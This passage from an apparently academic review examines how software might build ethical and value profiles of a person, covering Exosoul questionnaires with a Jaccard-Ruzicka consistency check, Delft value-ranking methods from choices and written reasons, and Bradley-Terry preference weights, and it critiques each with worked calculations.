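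This strategy has a serious problem as a theory of dispositions. Donati and colleagues cite Manley and Wasserman's *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008) for it, but that paper describes the strategy in order to reject it. Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, goes through Manley and Wasserman's main example, a sturdy concrete block with one weak spot. The block breaks if it lands on a particular corner at exactly the right angle and with the right force. A conditional that specifies that fall is true of the block, although nobody would call the block fragile. Adding more detail doesn't help, because a more detailed conditional can still describe that unusual fall. Manley and Wasserman instead propose that an object is disposed to break when dropped if it would break in a suitable proportion of the ways of dropping it.

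A description of a disposition can also be empty. "The glass would break unless something interfered" can amount to "the glass would break unless it didn't". Azzano and Raimondi think this risk is especially serious for virtues. A man who refuses to give to beggars out of prejudice could claim a disposition to give to everyone except the people he is prejudiced against. He would then count as generous, as would anyone else whose every failure was written into the conditions as an exception.

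These objections matter less for designing an assistant than for metaphysics. Marta's assistant doesn't have to decide whether she is generous. If she would hold back in one kind of case, a record that includes that exception serves her better than one that calls her generous. A list of definite conditions isn't empty either, because a program can check whether each one holds. The strategy could therefore work in practice even if it fails philosophically, provided that people behave consistently once the situation is specific enough and that designers can identify the features that matter.

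There is fairly good evidence that people behave in regular ways. The psychologist Walter Mischel and his colleagues watched children at a summer treatment camp and described each child by a set of if-then patterns. One boy, for instance, was unlikely to become verbally aggressive when a peer teased him, which was not true of another child. The philosopher John Doris argues from experiments such as the one with the crash that most people lack compassion as a general trait, but he too accepts that people have "local" traits, which show up reliably in narrow types of situation. This supports storing narrow conditionals about a person, but it is also a reason for caution about extending them to different situations, as an ethical profile has to do.

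Identifying the right features is harder. Mischel distinguished the features an observer would list, such as being in a bowling alley or an office, from the features that matter to the person. Someone who feels criticised in both places may react defensively in both, even though an observer would classify them as different situations. *Errors about errors* makes the related objection that experiments on character ignore how the subject interprets the situation. A questionnaire designer, like Mischel's observer, may classify scenarios by features that don't matter to the respondent.

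Donati and colleagues also weaken their assumption by presuming that, when a helpful person acts selfishly, some factor stopped the disposition from showing. They suggest that a finer-grained model could include this factor, but that means the antecedent did not contain all the relevant conditions. And if an unlisted factor can explain any lapse, no behaviour could show that the record is wrong.

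Adding the missing factors multiplies the number of situations to test. Five true-or-false features describe 32 possible situations and ten describe 1,024, while a questionnaire with thirteen scenarios tests thirteen at most. Each condition added to a record makes it more accurate, but the record then applies to fewer situations.

Treating a disposition as a proportion would let the software record its strength. If Marta answered five variants of the post office case and helped in four, the software could record a strong tendency with a known exception. Donati and colleagues agree that dispositions come in degrees, but their records are all or nothing, because one answer per situation gives them hardly any basis for recording degrees. They mention probabilistic rules and fuzzy logic, which allows statements to be partly true, as ways to record finer differences in future.

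### How an answer becomes a record

The designer does most of this conversion before Marta sees the question, starting by describing the situation in true-or-false features. For the park with the fruit trees, Donati and colleagues list that the property is private, nobody is observing, access control is present (the gate) but not activated, and a desirable object is present. For the post office, they list a public service place, readiness to leave, a broken queue system and a chaotic situation. The second list omits that someone needs help, which is the feature the paper uses to link the post office to other cases. Both lists are only illustrations, but a profile built on the second would lose the most useful part of Marta's answer.

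The designer then gives every available action an action denotation, which consists of four ratings from 1 to 5 on the considerations that respondents use for their reasons. The paper suggests these:

| Action | Effects on others | Effects on me | Social norms | Personal experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the clerk | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Take the fruit | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Leave the fruit | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
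| Swap slots with the man in the wheelchair | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Keep the slot | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The ratings apply to an action in a particular setting. According to the paper, the norms rating for taking the fruit could rise from 1 to 3 if the park were public, because the act would conflict less with what people expect.

It isn't obvious what these numbers measure. The paper defines the first rating as whether the action has consequences for others. By that definition, taking the fruit should score at least as high as leaving it, which changes nothing for anyone, but the table gives taking it a 1 and leaving it a 5. The numbers make more sense if they describe a typical person's reasons for each action, since people who leave the fruit are thinking of others and people who take it aren't. On this reading, an encoding is the designer's guess about why people act as they do.

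Marta now picks an action and rates the four considerations. The program compares her ratings $J$ with the designer's ratings $A$ for the action she picked, using a measure called the Jaccard-Ruzicka index:

$$\mathrm{Ruz}(J, A) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{4} \min(j_i, a_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{4} \max(j_i, a_i)}$$

For each consideration, the program takes the smaller of the two ratings and adds up the four results. It does the same with the larger ratings, then divides the first sum by the second. Identical ratings give 1. On a scale from 1 to 5 the index can't fall below 4/20, or 0.2. The answer counts as consistent if

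$$\mathrm{Ruz}(J, A) > 1 - \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance that the designer chooses.

In the paper's example, a respondent takes the fruit and gives the justification (1, 5, 1, 5). She cared about the effects on herself and her own experience, and hardly at all about other people or norms. The encoding for taking the fruit is (1, 4, 1, 3), so the index is

$$\frac{1+4+1+3}{1+5+1+5} = \frac{9}{12} = 0.75.$$

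With $\varepsilon$ at 0.3 the threshold is 0.7, and her answer passes. The program then stores a disposition:

$$\big(\text{park setting},\ \{(1,4,1,3),\ (5,2,5,4)\}\big) \mapsto (1,4,1,3)$$

The recorded disposition means that she tends to choose the first kind of action when these two kinds are available in a setting like this. If the index had been 0.7 or lower, the program would have stored nothing.

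The record names the rejected option because people's choices can depend on what else is on offer. Someone may choose the apple when offered an apple, a peach and a pear, but choose the peach when there is no pear. For a similar reason, Donati and colleagues warn against reading the arrow as logical implication. An implication stays true when someone adds a fact to its "if" part, but a new fact about the park could reverse this person's choice.

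### The earlier version

Donati and colleagues had no formula for the consistency check in their 2024 paper. They assumed that a computable function, which they called a "moral oracle", existed to do it, and they specified only a few of its results. For example, refusing to help the clerk was inconsistent with rating effects on others highly. Taking the fruit was consistent with a low rating for the law, and the system would then record that the person was disposed to be "law defying".

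A formula that a program can run is an improvement on an oracle, and so is dropping the label "law defying", which is a broad claim to base on one answer about a piece of fruit. But the oracle's verdicts depended only on the consideration the scenario was written to emphasize, while the index uses all four, so someone whose main reason fits the action can now fail because of her other ratings.

Anyone who combines numbers from these papers also has to reorder them. Alfieri and colleagues' 2023 questionnaire and the 2024 model put personal experience third and respect for the law fourth, while the 2026 model puts social norms third and personal experience fourth. Suppose a respondent leaves the fruit mainly because of the law, rating effects on others 3, effects on herself 2, experience 2 and the law 5. In the 2026 order her justification is (3, 2, 5, 2), which scores 12/16, or 0.75, and passes.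 A program that read the older data without reordering it would use (3, 2, 2, 5), get 11/17, or 0.65, and discard an ordinary answer. The 2026 wording is also broader, since social norms include more than the law.

### Testing the check

Donati and colleagues worked through a single invented answer and report no data, so it is unknown how the check would work on real respondents' answers. But their formula and encodings are precise enough to test on paper. The calculations below, which do not appear in their work, apply the formula to their encodings in the 2026 order, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.3 and a threshold of 0.7.

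| Justification | Compared with | Index | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer's own ratings for swapping (4, 4, 4, 5) | Keep the slot | 12/17 = 0.71 | Passes |
| The same rating throughout (3, 3, 3, 3) | Swap slots | 12/17 = 0.71 | Passes |
| The same rating throughout (3, 3, 3, 3) | Keep the slot | 10/14 = 0.71 | Passes |
| Fruit for a neighbour (5, 2, 1, 4) | Take the fruit | 7/14 = 0.50 | Discarded |
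| Fruit for a neighbour (5, 2, 1, 4) | Leave the fruit | 12/16 = 0.75 | Passes |
| A willing helper (5, 2, 2, 5) | Help the clerk | 10/16 = 0.63 | Discarded |

In the wheelchair case, the check hardly distinguishes between the two actions. A user could keep his slot, give the reasons the designer wrote down for swapping, and pass. A user who kept his slot and clicked 3 on every line to get to the end could also pass. Four ratings from 1 to 5 allow 625 justifications, of which 242 pass for swapping, 167 pass for keeping the slot, and 92 pass for both. More than half of the justifications that pass for keeping the slot therefore also pass for swapping. These counts don't predict how many people would pass, because real answers won't be spread evenly over the 625.

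The damage is limited because the program still records which action the user chose. Similar reasons for opposite actions can also be genuine, since two people may both take the man's need and their own morning seriously and still decide differently. But a check that accepts almost the same reasons for opposite actions is poor at catching careless or confused answers, which is its main use.

In the park, the encodings are so far apart (7/18, or 0.39) that no justification can pass for both actions, but sensible answers can fail. A woman might see fruit that will otherwise rot and take some for a neighbour who can't get out. She rates effects on others 5, effects on herself 2, norms 1 and experience 4. Her reasons are clear and fit her action, but the designer assumed that people take fruit for themselves, so she scores 0.50 and the program stores nothing. If she had given the same ratings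 and said she would leave the fruit, she would have passed. The 2024 oracle would probably have accepted her answer, since she gave the law little weight, but it would have recorded her as law defying.

Donati and colleagues describe the willing helper in the last row a few pages before they introduce the index, as someone who helps the clerk because of the consequences for others and expects some gratification from it. At the tolerance they use for the fruit, their formula would reject her because the encoding for helping gives personal experience a 1, although respondents in Alfieri and colleagues' pilot tended to rate it highly whatever the case. Someone who rates it 5 can still pass with 12/16, or 0.75, by matching the designer exactly on the other three. If she rates any of those one point lower, she scores 11/16, or 0.69, and fails.

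In a more favourable comparison from the pilot, the average ratings of the 76 people who would not take the fruit, put into the 2026 order, score 0.76 against the encoding for leaving it. The designer's guess about that group was therefore reasonable. But individual ratings varied a good deal around the average, which can pass even if most of the 76 people would not.

The check is also stricter for some actions than others. At the same tolerance, 162 of the 625 justifications pass for leaving the fruit, but only 51 pass for taking it. The designer's ratings add up to 16 for leaving it and 9 for taking it. The index measures differences relative to these totals, so a one-point disagreement counts for more when the total is small. People who choose an action with low ratings therefore have to match the designer more closely to get into the record. Nothing in the paper suggests this was intended,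 and a measure based on the plain distance between ratings would avoid it.

### What the software keeps

The program uses the respondent's ratings only to decide whether to accept her answer. It then discards them and stores the designer's ratings. Suppose two users would both swap slots with the man in the wheelchair, one because of his disability and the other because her own morning is free. The first answers (5, 2, 4, 4) and scores 0.78, and the second answers (2, 5, 3, 4) and scores 0.72. Both pass, and the program gives them identical records, although the point of asking for justifications was to tell such people apart.

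Someone whose reasons differ more from the designer's loses the answer. A respondent who sees most situations as the designer does therefore keeps most of her thirteen answers, while one with unusual reasons ends up with a profile based on few answers, even though people with unusual views most need a personal profile.

Donati and colleagues have replies to parts of this, one of which is that the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is adjustable. Setting it to 1 accepts every answer. They say that setting it to 0 would accept only perfect matches, but it would reject everything, because the index would have to exceed 1 and it never does. Requiring "at least" instead of "more than" would easily fix this.

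Adjusting the tolerance doesn't solve the larger problem. The woman with the neighbour scores 0.50 for taking the fruit, while a respondent who clicked 3 on every line scores 8/13, or 0.62, so any tolerance that accepts her answer also accepts his. Accepting hers would not help her much anyway, because the program would then store (1, 4, 1, 3), the ratings of someone who took the fruit for herself. Tightening the tolerance creates another problem. In the wheelchair case, the justification (4, 4, 3, 3) scores 0.82 for swapping and 0.86 for keeping the slot, so it passes for both unless $\varepsilon$ is below 0.18. At that level, the paper's own fruit example fails.

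They reasonably argue that having only a few coarse considerations makes it easier to apply an answer elsewhere. But this doesn't justify replacing the respondent's four ratings with the designer's, which are just as coarse.

The most promising reply is that the encodings need not be the same for everyone. Donati and colleagues treat them as objective "for simplicity" but allow for individual ones. With individual encodings, the woman who took fruit for her neighbour could have that act recorded as done for others. But her questionnaire contains ratings only for the action she chose, so she would also have to rate the other one, doubling the number of ratings in an already long questionnaire. If her own ratings became the encoding, the index would always be 1, so a designer would need another way to detect careless answers, such as repeating a question.

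Anyone with access to the pilot data could find out how much of this matters in practice. The 88 completed questionnaires contain 1,144 choices with their ratings. Once a designer had encoded the eleven scenarios that the paper leaves out, a short program could count how many answers pass the check and list which respondents gave them.

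## Ranking a person's values from choices and written reasons

Researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands developed a method in which a person's reasons can change the result, whereas in Donati and colleagues' program they only decide whether her answer counts. *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022) describes how to estimate a person's value ranking, the order of importance she gives her values, from her choices and what she wrote about them. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2025) adds a way of questioning people whose choices and reasons conflict. Both papers use a survey about energy policy, so applying the method to moral dilemmas means extending it to a different kind of question.

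### The value-option matrix

In April and May 2020, 1,376 people took part in an online consultation for the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Each divided 100 points among six energy policies and could then write a reason for each policy they gave points to. In all, 876 people wrote 3,229 reasons. Four annotators marked the values these reasons mentioned, and the researchers used five of the most frequent: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership (someone taking charge of the energy system), cooperation, and self-determination (residents deciding for themselves).

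A value-option matrix records which values are relevant to which options. Everyone starts with the same matrix, in which a cell contains 1 if at least 20 of the written reasons for that option mentioned that value, and 0 otherwise. The initial matrix is therefore based on what participants wrote, whereas Donati and colleagues' encodings come from the designer. The table shows the matrix with the points from Liscio and colleagues' worked example.

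| | Municipality leads | Residents do it themselves | Market decides | A few large sites | Energy storage | Major energy supplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Points given** | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 20 | |
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
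| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

The simplest method, called C, uses choices only. It gives each value the points of every policy to which the value is relevant. Nature and landscape, for example, gets 10 + 20 + 20 + 0 + 20 = 70. If $VO$ is the matrix and $C$ the list of points, the scores are

$$U = VO \times C^{\top}.$$

Sorting the scores gives this person's ranking: cost-effectiveness, cooperation, nature, leadership, self-determination.

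Much of this ranking depends little on the person. Cost-effectiveness has a 1 in every column of the matrix, so it scores 100 for everyone, as Liscio and colleagues point out. Cooperation has a 1 wherever leadership does, so it can never score lower than leadership, and nature can never score lower than self-determination for the same reason. Six of the ten pairs of values therefore come out in the same order, or tied, however participants divide their points. The matrix also doesn't record how often people mentioned a value. For the policy of letting the municipality lead, 349 reasons mentioned leadership and 35 mentioned self-determination, but both count as 1.

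### How a written reason changes the ranking

Method M uses only the written reasons. It counts how many of a person's reasons mention each value and ranks the values by that count. If someone wrote a single reason, about cooperation, then cooperation would rank first and the other four values would tie.

Three further methods combine choices and reasons. The tie-breaking method (TB) keeps the ranking from choices and uses the reasons only when two values have the same score. In the paper's example, points of (30, 40, 10, 20, 0, 0) give leadership and cooperation 80 each. If the person mentioned cooperation but not leadership in their reasons, TB ranks cooperation higher.

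Method MC lets reasons override choices. Suppose the person in the table wrote a reason only for letting the market decide, which was that companies and residents should work out together what to build. The method then works as follows.

1. An annotator labels the reason as cooperation.
2. The program looks for values that rank above cooperation on the basis of her choices but that she didn't mention. There is only one, cost-effectiveness.
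3. It concludes that cost-effectiveness was not why she supported the market option, and changes that cell of her matrix from 1 to 0.
4. It recalculates the scores. Cost-effectiveness loses the market option's 30 points and falls to 70, and cooperation, still at 80, is now her most important value.

Method MO detects inconsistencies between the reasons a person gives for different policies. In the paper's example, a person cites leadership as the reason for supporting the municipal leadership policy and self-determination as the reason for supporting the residents' policy. The starting matrix counts both values as relevant to both policies. MO removes self-determination from the municipal policy and leadership from the residents' policy because the person did not cite them there.

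The next table applies MC and MO to the same points. The last three rows are calculations from the published algorithms and do not appear in the papers.

| Written reasons | Cost | Nature | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (C) | 100 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 30 |
| Cooperation, for the market option (MC) | 70 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 30 |
| Self-determination, for the residents' option (MC) | 80 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 30 |
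| Leadership, for the municipal option, and self-determination, for the residents' option (MO) | 100 | 70 | 40 | 80 | 20 |

The third row shows a weakness of MC. This person's only stated reason was self-determination, so the program took 20 points from each of the other values. Self-determination is still last because the others all started well ahead. MC can only turn a 1 into a 0, so it lowers the values a person left out without raising the one she named. If someone cites cooperation as her reason for supporting energy storage, the matrix keeps its 0 in that cell and cooperation gets none of the storage points. Turning that 0 into a 1 would be an obvious improvement.

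The printed steps of the algorithm also omit a check that Liscio and colleagues describe, which stops MC from removing any value that the person mentioned in one of her reasons. Without it, MC could remove cost-effectiveness from the cooperation option even if the person wrote that cooperation would also keep costs down. A developer who reuses the method should add the check.

### Why reasons outrank choices

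A choice alone doesn't show why someone made it, which is a good argument for collecting reasons but not, by itself, for putting them above choices. To justify that priority, the Delft researchers assume, following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, that valuing something affects how a person deliberates. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, lists Scheffler's four conditions for valuing a thing for its own sake: the person believes it is good, is prone to certain emotions about it, experiences those emotions as appropriate, and tends to treat considerations about it as reasons for action. Siebert and colleagues build on the last condition, arguing that if Alice values online privacy, she will count it as a reason when it is at stake and bring it up when friends discuss what to post. A value that influenced a choice should therefore appear in the person's explanation of that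 choice.

When a person's written reason conflicts with her choice, the methods treat the matrix as wrong about why she made the choice, rather than treating the choice as a mistake. The matrix is based on what all the participants wrote, so the conflict is between her reason for supporting a policy and the reasons other people gave for supporting the same policy. This makes it hard to object to preferring her own reason.

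The inference that an omitted value mattered less is more doubtful. People who write a line or two in a survey may skip whatever seems obvious. *Value Faces* (2026) found a similar problem when a language model rated how strongly people expressed ten values in their conversations. Unless the model could answer "no data", it gave artificially low ratings to values that had not come up. MC's rule also treats an unmentioned value as less important.

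Scheffler's condition is also about whether someone values a thing at all, but ranking someone's values requires knowing how much they value each one. Alice can value privacy and still post a photo of her conference talk because recognition matters more to her on that occasion. If she mentions only recognition when explaining the post, it doesn't follow that privacy ranks lower for her in general.

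Kubala's own argument suggests that choices should sometimes take priority over written reasons. His example is Rafael, who considers professional sport a waste of time but, while living in Munich, starts following the 2008 European football championship. He watches the matches, learns about the players and is upset when Germany loses the final. Kubala concludes that Rafael values football without believing it valuable. If asked to justify an evening in the pub, Rafael might well not mention football, and his behaviour would be the better guide to what he values. Always putting reasons first assumes that people can report what moves them. Whether they can is a separate question from how to combine choices and reasons.

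### How well the methods matched human judges

Two evaluators who knew the survey but not how the methods worked read participants' points and written reasons. For each participant, they compared up to four pairs of values and judged whether one mattered more to that person, both mattered equally, or they couldn't tell. They made 1,047 judgments and answered "I do not know" in 281 of them.

The best method ran MO, MC and TB in that order. On the pairs where the evaluators agreed, it matched them 2.64 times as often as using choices alone did. Method M did nearly as well as this combination. MC also beat choices alone, while MO did slightly worse than choices alone. In the average rankings, leadership came first when the researchers used only reasons, and last or joint last when they used only choices.

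The ratio of 2.64 is less impressive than it sounds, because choices alone did so badly. No method can match the evaluators more than 100% of the time, so choices alone matched them at most 38% of the time, while guessing at random among the three possible answers would match about 33%. Such a low rate is to be expected of a method that fixes six of the ten comparisons in advance. The researchers also drew the pairs from rankings on which their methods diverged, which makes the gap wider than it would be over all pairs. And they chose the order MO, MC, TB after finding that it did better than starting with MC.

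The figure is also sensitive to details. Siebert and colleagues reported 3.31 in 2022 from the same evaluators' judgments. The two versions' starting matrices differ in one cell, and the later version passes the updated matrix, not just the ranking, from one method to the next, which probably accounts for the change.

A bigger problem is that the evaluators often disagreed. They judged the same pair for the same participant 269 times and gave the same answer 122 times (45%). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.247. The ratio of 2.64 comes from those 122 cases, which are probably the easy ones, where a participant plainly wrote about one value and not the other. Such cases favour any method that counts mentions.

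Because nobody asked the participants about their own rankings, the evaluation can show that the combined method interprets their explanations roughly as outside readers do, but not that either the method or the readers got the rankings right. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that consulting participants would be the most effective check. A later paper, *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026), nevertheless uses the estimated rankings and matrices as the participants' value systems and looks for agreements among them.

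The results still support collecting reasons, since a program that had them agreed much more closely with human readers than one that didn't. They give little support for the more elaborate methods, because counting mentions did almost as well. But method M, which counts mentions, can't rank values for the 500 participants who wrote nothing, and the combined method has to rely on their choices alone.

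### Finding the values in text automatically

The evaluation used values that people had labeled by hand. An assistant would need software to label values, so Liscio and colleagues trained RobBERT, a Dutch language model, to do it. The model reached an F1 score of 0.64, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that it finds.

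These errors seem to have a limited effect on the rankings. The researchers measured the difference between two rankings by adding 2 for every pair of values in opposite order and 1 for every pair tied in only one ranking, which gives a total between 0 and 20 for five values. Replacing the human labels with the model's labels changed a person's ranking by 1.88 on average, slightly less than one reversed pair. But the model was trained on the same texts it labelled, so the effect would probably be larger for new users.

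Newer language models can label values from written instructions, without special training. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify the Values Behind Arguments* (Senthilkumar, Homayounirad and Siebert, 2025), GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model by then, performed almost as well as a specially trained model. Later results are better. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) used two versions of GPT-4.1, one to detect values and one to judge whether the text favoured them. The labels agreed with human annotators at a kappa of about 0.62 on 240 examples, while two humans agreed with each other at 0.75 on whether a value was present. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) cites two studies from the same year in which language models agreed with the human consensus more than individual annotators agreed with one another.

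Predicting a consensus label is easier than predicting how one person will label a text. In *Taking a SEAT*, Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) had five computer science students label 50 reasons from the same Dutch energy survey, this time with 20 groups of values. The students' agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.014. A small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, then predicted each student's labels with an average F1 of 0.217. Its best result was 0.444, for one student, when it was given that student's labels for the sentiment, emotion, argument and topic of the text in question and nine others. A stronger model would probably do better, but no model can recover a single correct answer when readers differ this much.

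Method M ranks values by counting them, so miscounting matters more than the occasional wrong label. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, compared a trained classifier with expert labels for 14,569 sentences from news and political manifestos. With its default settings, the classifier found 39% too few mentions of values. After tuning for the best F1, it found 28% too many. The best general language model they tested, Gemma-2-9B, miscounted the total by 54% to 86%. A ranking would stay mostly the same if software missed every value equally often, but if it missed cooperation more often than cost, the ranking would shift for everyone who cares about cooperation. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) argues for this reason that researchers should report which values a model mistakes for which, as well as its overall accuracy.

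Even a correct reading of a text may not reveal what its writer values. *Value Portrait* (2025) took 20 statements from ValueNet, a collection of sentences labeled with values. It asked 40 people per statement whether they would say or do such a thing, and had them fill in a standard values questionnaire. The label matched a value that correlated with people's answers for only one statement. "I bought her gifts from Amazon Prime" was labeled universalism, which means concern for all people and for nature, but people who said they would do this tended to score lower on universalism.

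Longer records help only partly. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with an AI companion for a month. A language model then filled in a 57-question values survey on their behalf. Its answers matched the participants' own moderately well, but it overestimated how much they valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition.

### Asking about the conflicts

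The simplest way to check whether a program has interpreted someone's reason correctly is to ask that person. Liscio and colleagues distinguish two causes of a conflict between a person's choices and reasons. If the software mislabeled the text, the person can correct the label. If the label is correct, her choices and reasons really do conflict, perhaps because she sees the policy's effects differently from other people or because she doesn't act on her values. She can then change her choice, add to her explanation or leave both as they are.

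When there are hundreds of participants, Liscio and colleagues proposed first asking those whose ranking from choices differs most from their ranking from reasons. They expected the software's worst mistakes to show up in these cases, so that correcting them would quickly improve its labels for everyone else.

The researchers tested the idea in a simulation because the survey had already ended, using the annotators' existing labels in place of participants' replies. RobBERT started with the labelled reasons of 10% of the available participants, and the strategy selected 39 more people at each step. The researchers compared this with choosing 39 people at random and with choosing the individual texts the model was least certain about. With all three approaches, the model came close to its full accuracy after receiving about 30% of the texts, and the new strategy showed no clear gain over random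 selection.

The distance measure is a likely cause. For the person who wrote one reason, about cooperation, the ranking from reasons puts cooperation first and ties everything else, while the ranking from choices has no ties. The distance between them is 8, the survey average. Only 2 of those points come from a conflict, the reversed order of cooperation and cost-effectiveness. The other 6 come from ties, because she didn't say how the remaining values compare. Someone whose reasons mentioned none of the five values would score 10 without contradicting anything. The strategy therefore tended to select people who had written little, as Liscio and colleagues noticed, and those people's answers gave the model less to learn from. Counting only reversed pairs would test the idea more fairly.

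This negative result matters less for a personal assistant, which has one user and can ask about every conflict it finds. Suppose Marta helps the post office clerk and writes that the queue would otherwise take all morning. Most people who help might write about kindness, so a matrix built from their answers would link her choice to kindness too. Her assistant could show her its interpretation, that saving time mattered more to her than kindness here, and let her correct it.

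A system could also ask a person to name her values instead of inferring them from her written reasons. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), participants pick the values relevant to a judgment from a list, add any that are missing and rank them by importance. They do this once for their own view and once for what they think their community expects, to keep the two separate. This takes more effort than writing a sentence, but it needs no classifier or outside evaluators.

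How the assistant asks may affect the answer. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) randomly assigned 200 adults to discuss a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or to read a fixed AI-written response to it, and measured their values before and after. The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. A short question with fixed wording is therefore safer for checking a ranking than an open-ended chat.

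## Estimating how much each consideration weighs with a person

A value ranking may put fair trade above cost, but it can't show how much extra somebody would pay for it. An assistant that shops for Marta needs to know such amounts, because most purchases trade one consideration off against another. A statistical model can estimate them by giving each feature of an option a weight, as Noothigattu and colleagues did with the features of car crashes. Estimating weights for one person, such as Marta, is harder because all the evidence has to come from her answers.

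### From weights to probabilities

The standard method is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Like the Moral Machine model, it compares the weighted sums of two options' features. With $x$ for the features and $\theta$ for the person's weights, the probability that she picks option $a$ over option $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\left(\theta^{\top}(x_a - x_b)\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

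The logistic function $\sigma$ replaces the cumulative normal curve and has nearly the same shape.

Suppose Marta is choosing between ordinary coffee and a certified brand that costs more. Certification adds 1.0 to a coffee's value for her, and each extra euro subtracts 0.2.

| Extra price | Difference in scores | Chance that she buys the certified coffee |
|---|---|---|
| 3 euros | 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 60% |
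| 5 euros | 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 | 50% |
| 8 euros | 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6 | 35% |

The ratio of the two weights shows that certification is worth 5 euros to Marta. The size of the weights shows how predictable her choices are. If both were twice as large, she would still be undecided at 5 euros, but her chance of buying would be 69% at 3 euros and 23% at 8 euros.

The program finds the weights that make Marta's answers most probable. With few answers, this can make the model overconfident. If Marta buys at 3 euros and refuses at 8, the fit keeps improving as the weights grow, so after two answers the model would predict nearly all her purchases with near certainty. Designers prevent this by penalizing large weights.

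### Features that always come together

More answers don't help if the questions are badly designed. Suppose every certified product in Marta's questionnaire was also local. Her choices then reveal only the sum of the two weights, and models that divide this sum very differently fit her choices equally well.

| Weight on certified | Weight on local | Chance of buying if certified and local, 3 euros extra | Chance of buying if certified but not local, 3 euros extra |
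|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 60% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 60% | 48% |

The three models make the same prediction for every question Marta has answered, and would do so after a thousand more of the same kind. Their predictions will differ on the first product that is only certified or only local. A penalty on the squares of the weights would select the even split, because the squares of two weights of 0.5 add up to less than the square of one weight of 1.0. That choice would result from the formula and wouldn't be evidence about Marta.

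Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, if the held-out questions have the same flaw. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) gives examples from three benchmark tasks where models learned from preferences had high test accuracy, but software that acted on them behaved poorly, even with plenty of data.

Features that overlap only partly cause a milder version of the problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, took AI responses scored for truthfulness and for following instructions, and simulated a judge who gave the second score three times the weight of the first. They trained models on the judge's choices without providing the scores. When the two scores had a correlation of 0.6 in training, the model correctly predicted 67.8% of new choices from the same mix of responses, but only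 59.7% from a mix where the correlation was negative. For a model trained on responses with uncorrelated scores, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 64.5% on that second mix. So the change of mix by itself lowered accuracy by about 5 points, and the overlap lowered it by about 3 more. Enough data would eventually separate two features that overlap partly, but no amount would separate two that overlap perfectly.

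Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend varying the features deliberately and asking people for their reasons. This is easy for shopping, since the designer can add a certified product from far away and a local one without a certificate. It is harder for moral scenarios. In Exosoul's post office, somebody needs help, no rule requires it, helping takes little sacrifice and the people in the queue are strangers. Any of these features could explain Marta's decision to help. Exosoul's thirteen scenarios also differ in many ways at once, so weights estimated from them would be badly confounded. A designer who wants weights should write several versions of a few scenarios, changing one feature at a time.

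An assistant that learns from real purchases has less control over the options a person chooses between. If Marta's usual shop stocks only coffee that is both local and certified, the assistant cannot tell from years of receipts which feature she is paying for.

### Naming the dimensions

A short list of features keeps the problem manageable but leaves out whatever the designer didn't think of. A language model can instead describe each option automatically, by converting its text into a list of thousands of numbers that represent its meaning. But any two options differ slightly in almost all of these numbers, so twenty answers aren't enough to tell which differences mattered. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) reduces the numbers to a few dimensions with names that a person can check. For moral dilemmas, the program works as follows.

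1. It picks 100 pairs of actions from a collection of everyday dilemmas, some pairs similar and some very different.
2. A language model writes five reasons for choosing each action.
3. The language model groups the reasons into themes and condenses them into dimensions, each with a name and a description of its two ends. Privacy, for example, runs from "public" to "private".
4. The language model compares pairs of actions on each dimension, such as which one is more private. A Bradley-Terry model turns these verdicts into a score for every action.
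5. A regression finds the combination of the 4,096 numbers describing an action that best reproduces its score, which lets the program place new actions on the same dimension.

The ten dimensions used in the experiment were moral integrity, social harmony, informality, adherence to tradition, efficiency, privacy, financial prudence, decisiveness, creativity and preference for structure. None is named after harm or fairness, which is odd for a list about ethics. The program chose these ten from a larger set because the actions in the collection differed most along them, so they are not necessarily the ones people care about most. The reasons also came from a language model, whereas in the Delft survey they came from participants.

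The names let the program ask for corrections. After each choice, it shows three statements about the dimensions on which the two actions differed most, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". The verb has five levels, from "downplay" to "prioritize", each with a number. In one version of the experiment, participants confirmed or removed each statement, and a removed statement counted as zero. In another, they could change the level. The program then averages the numbers for each dimension across all its appearances. If a statement about privacy appears four times at a level of 1.0 and Marta keeps it once, the average is 0.25.

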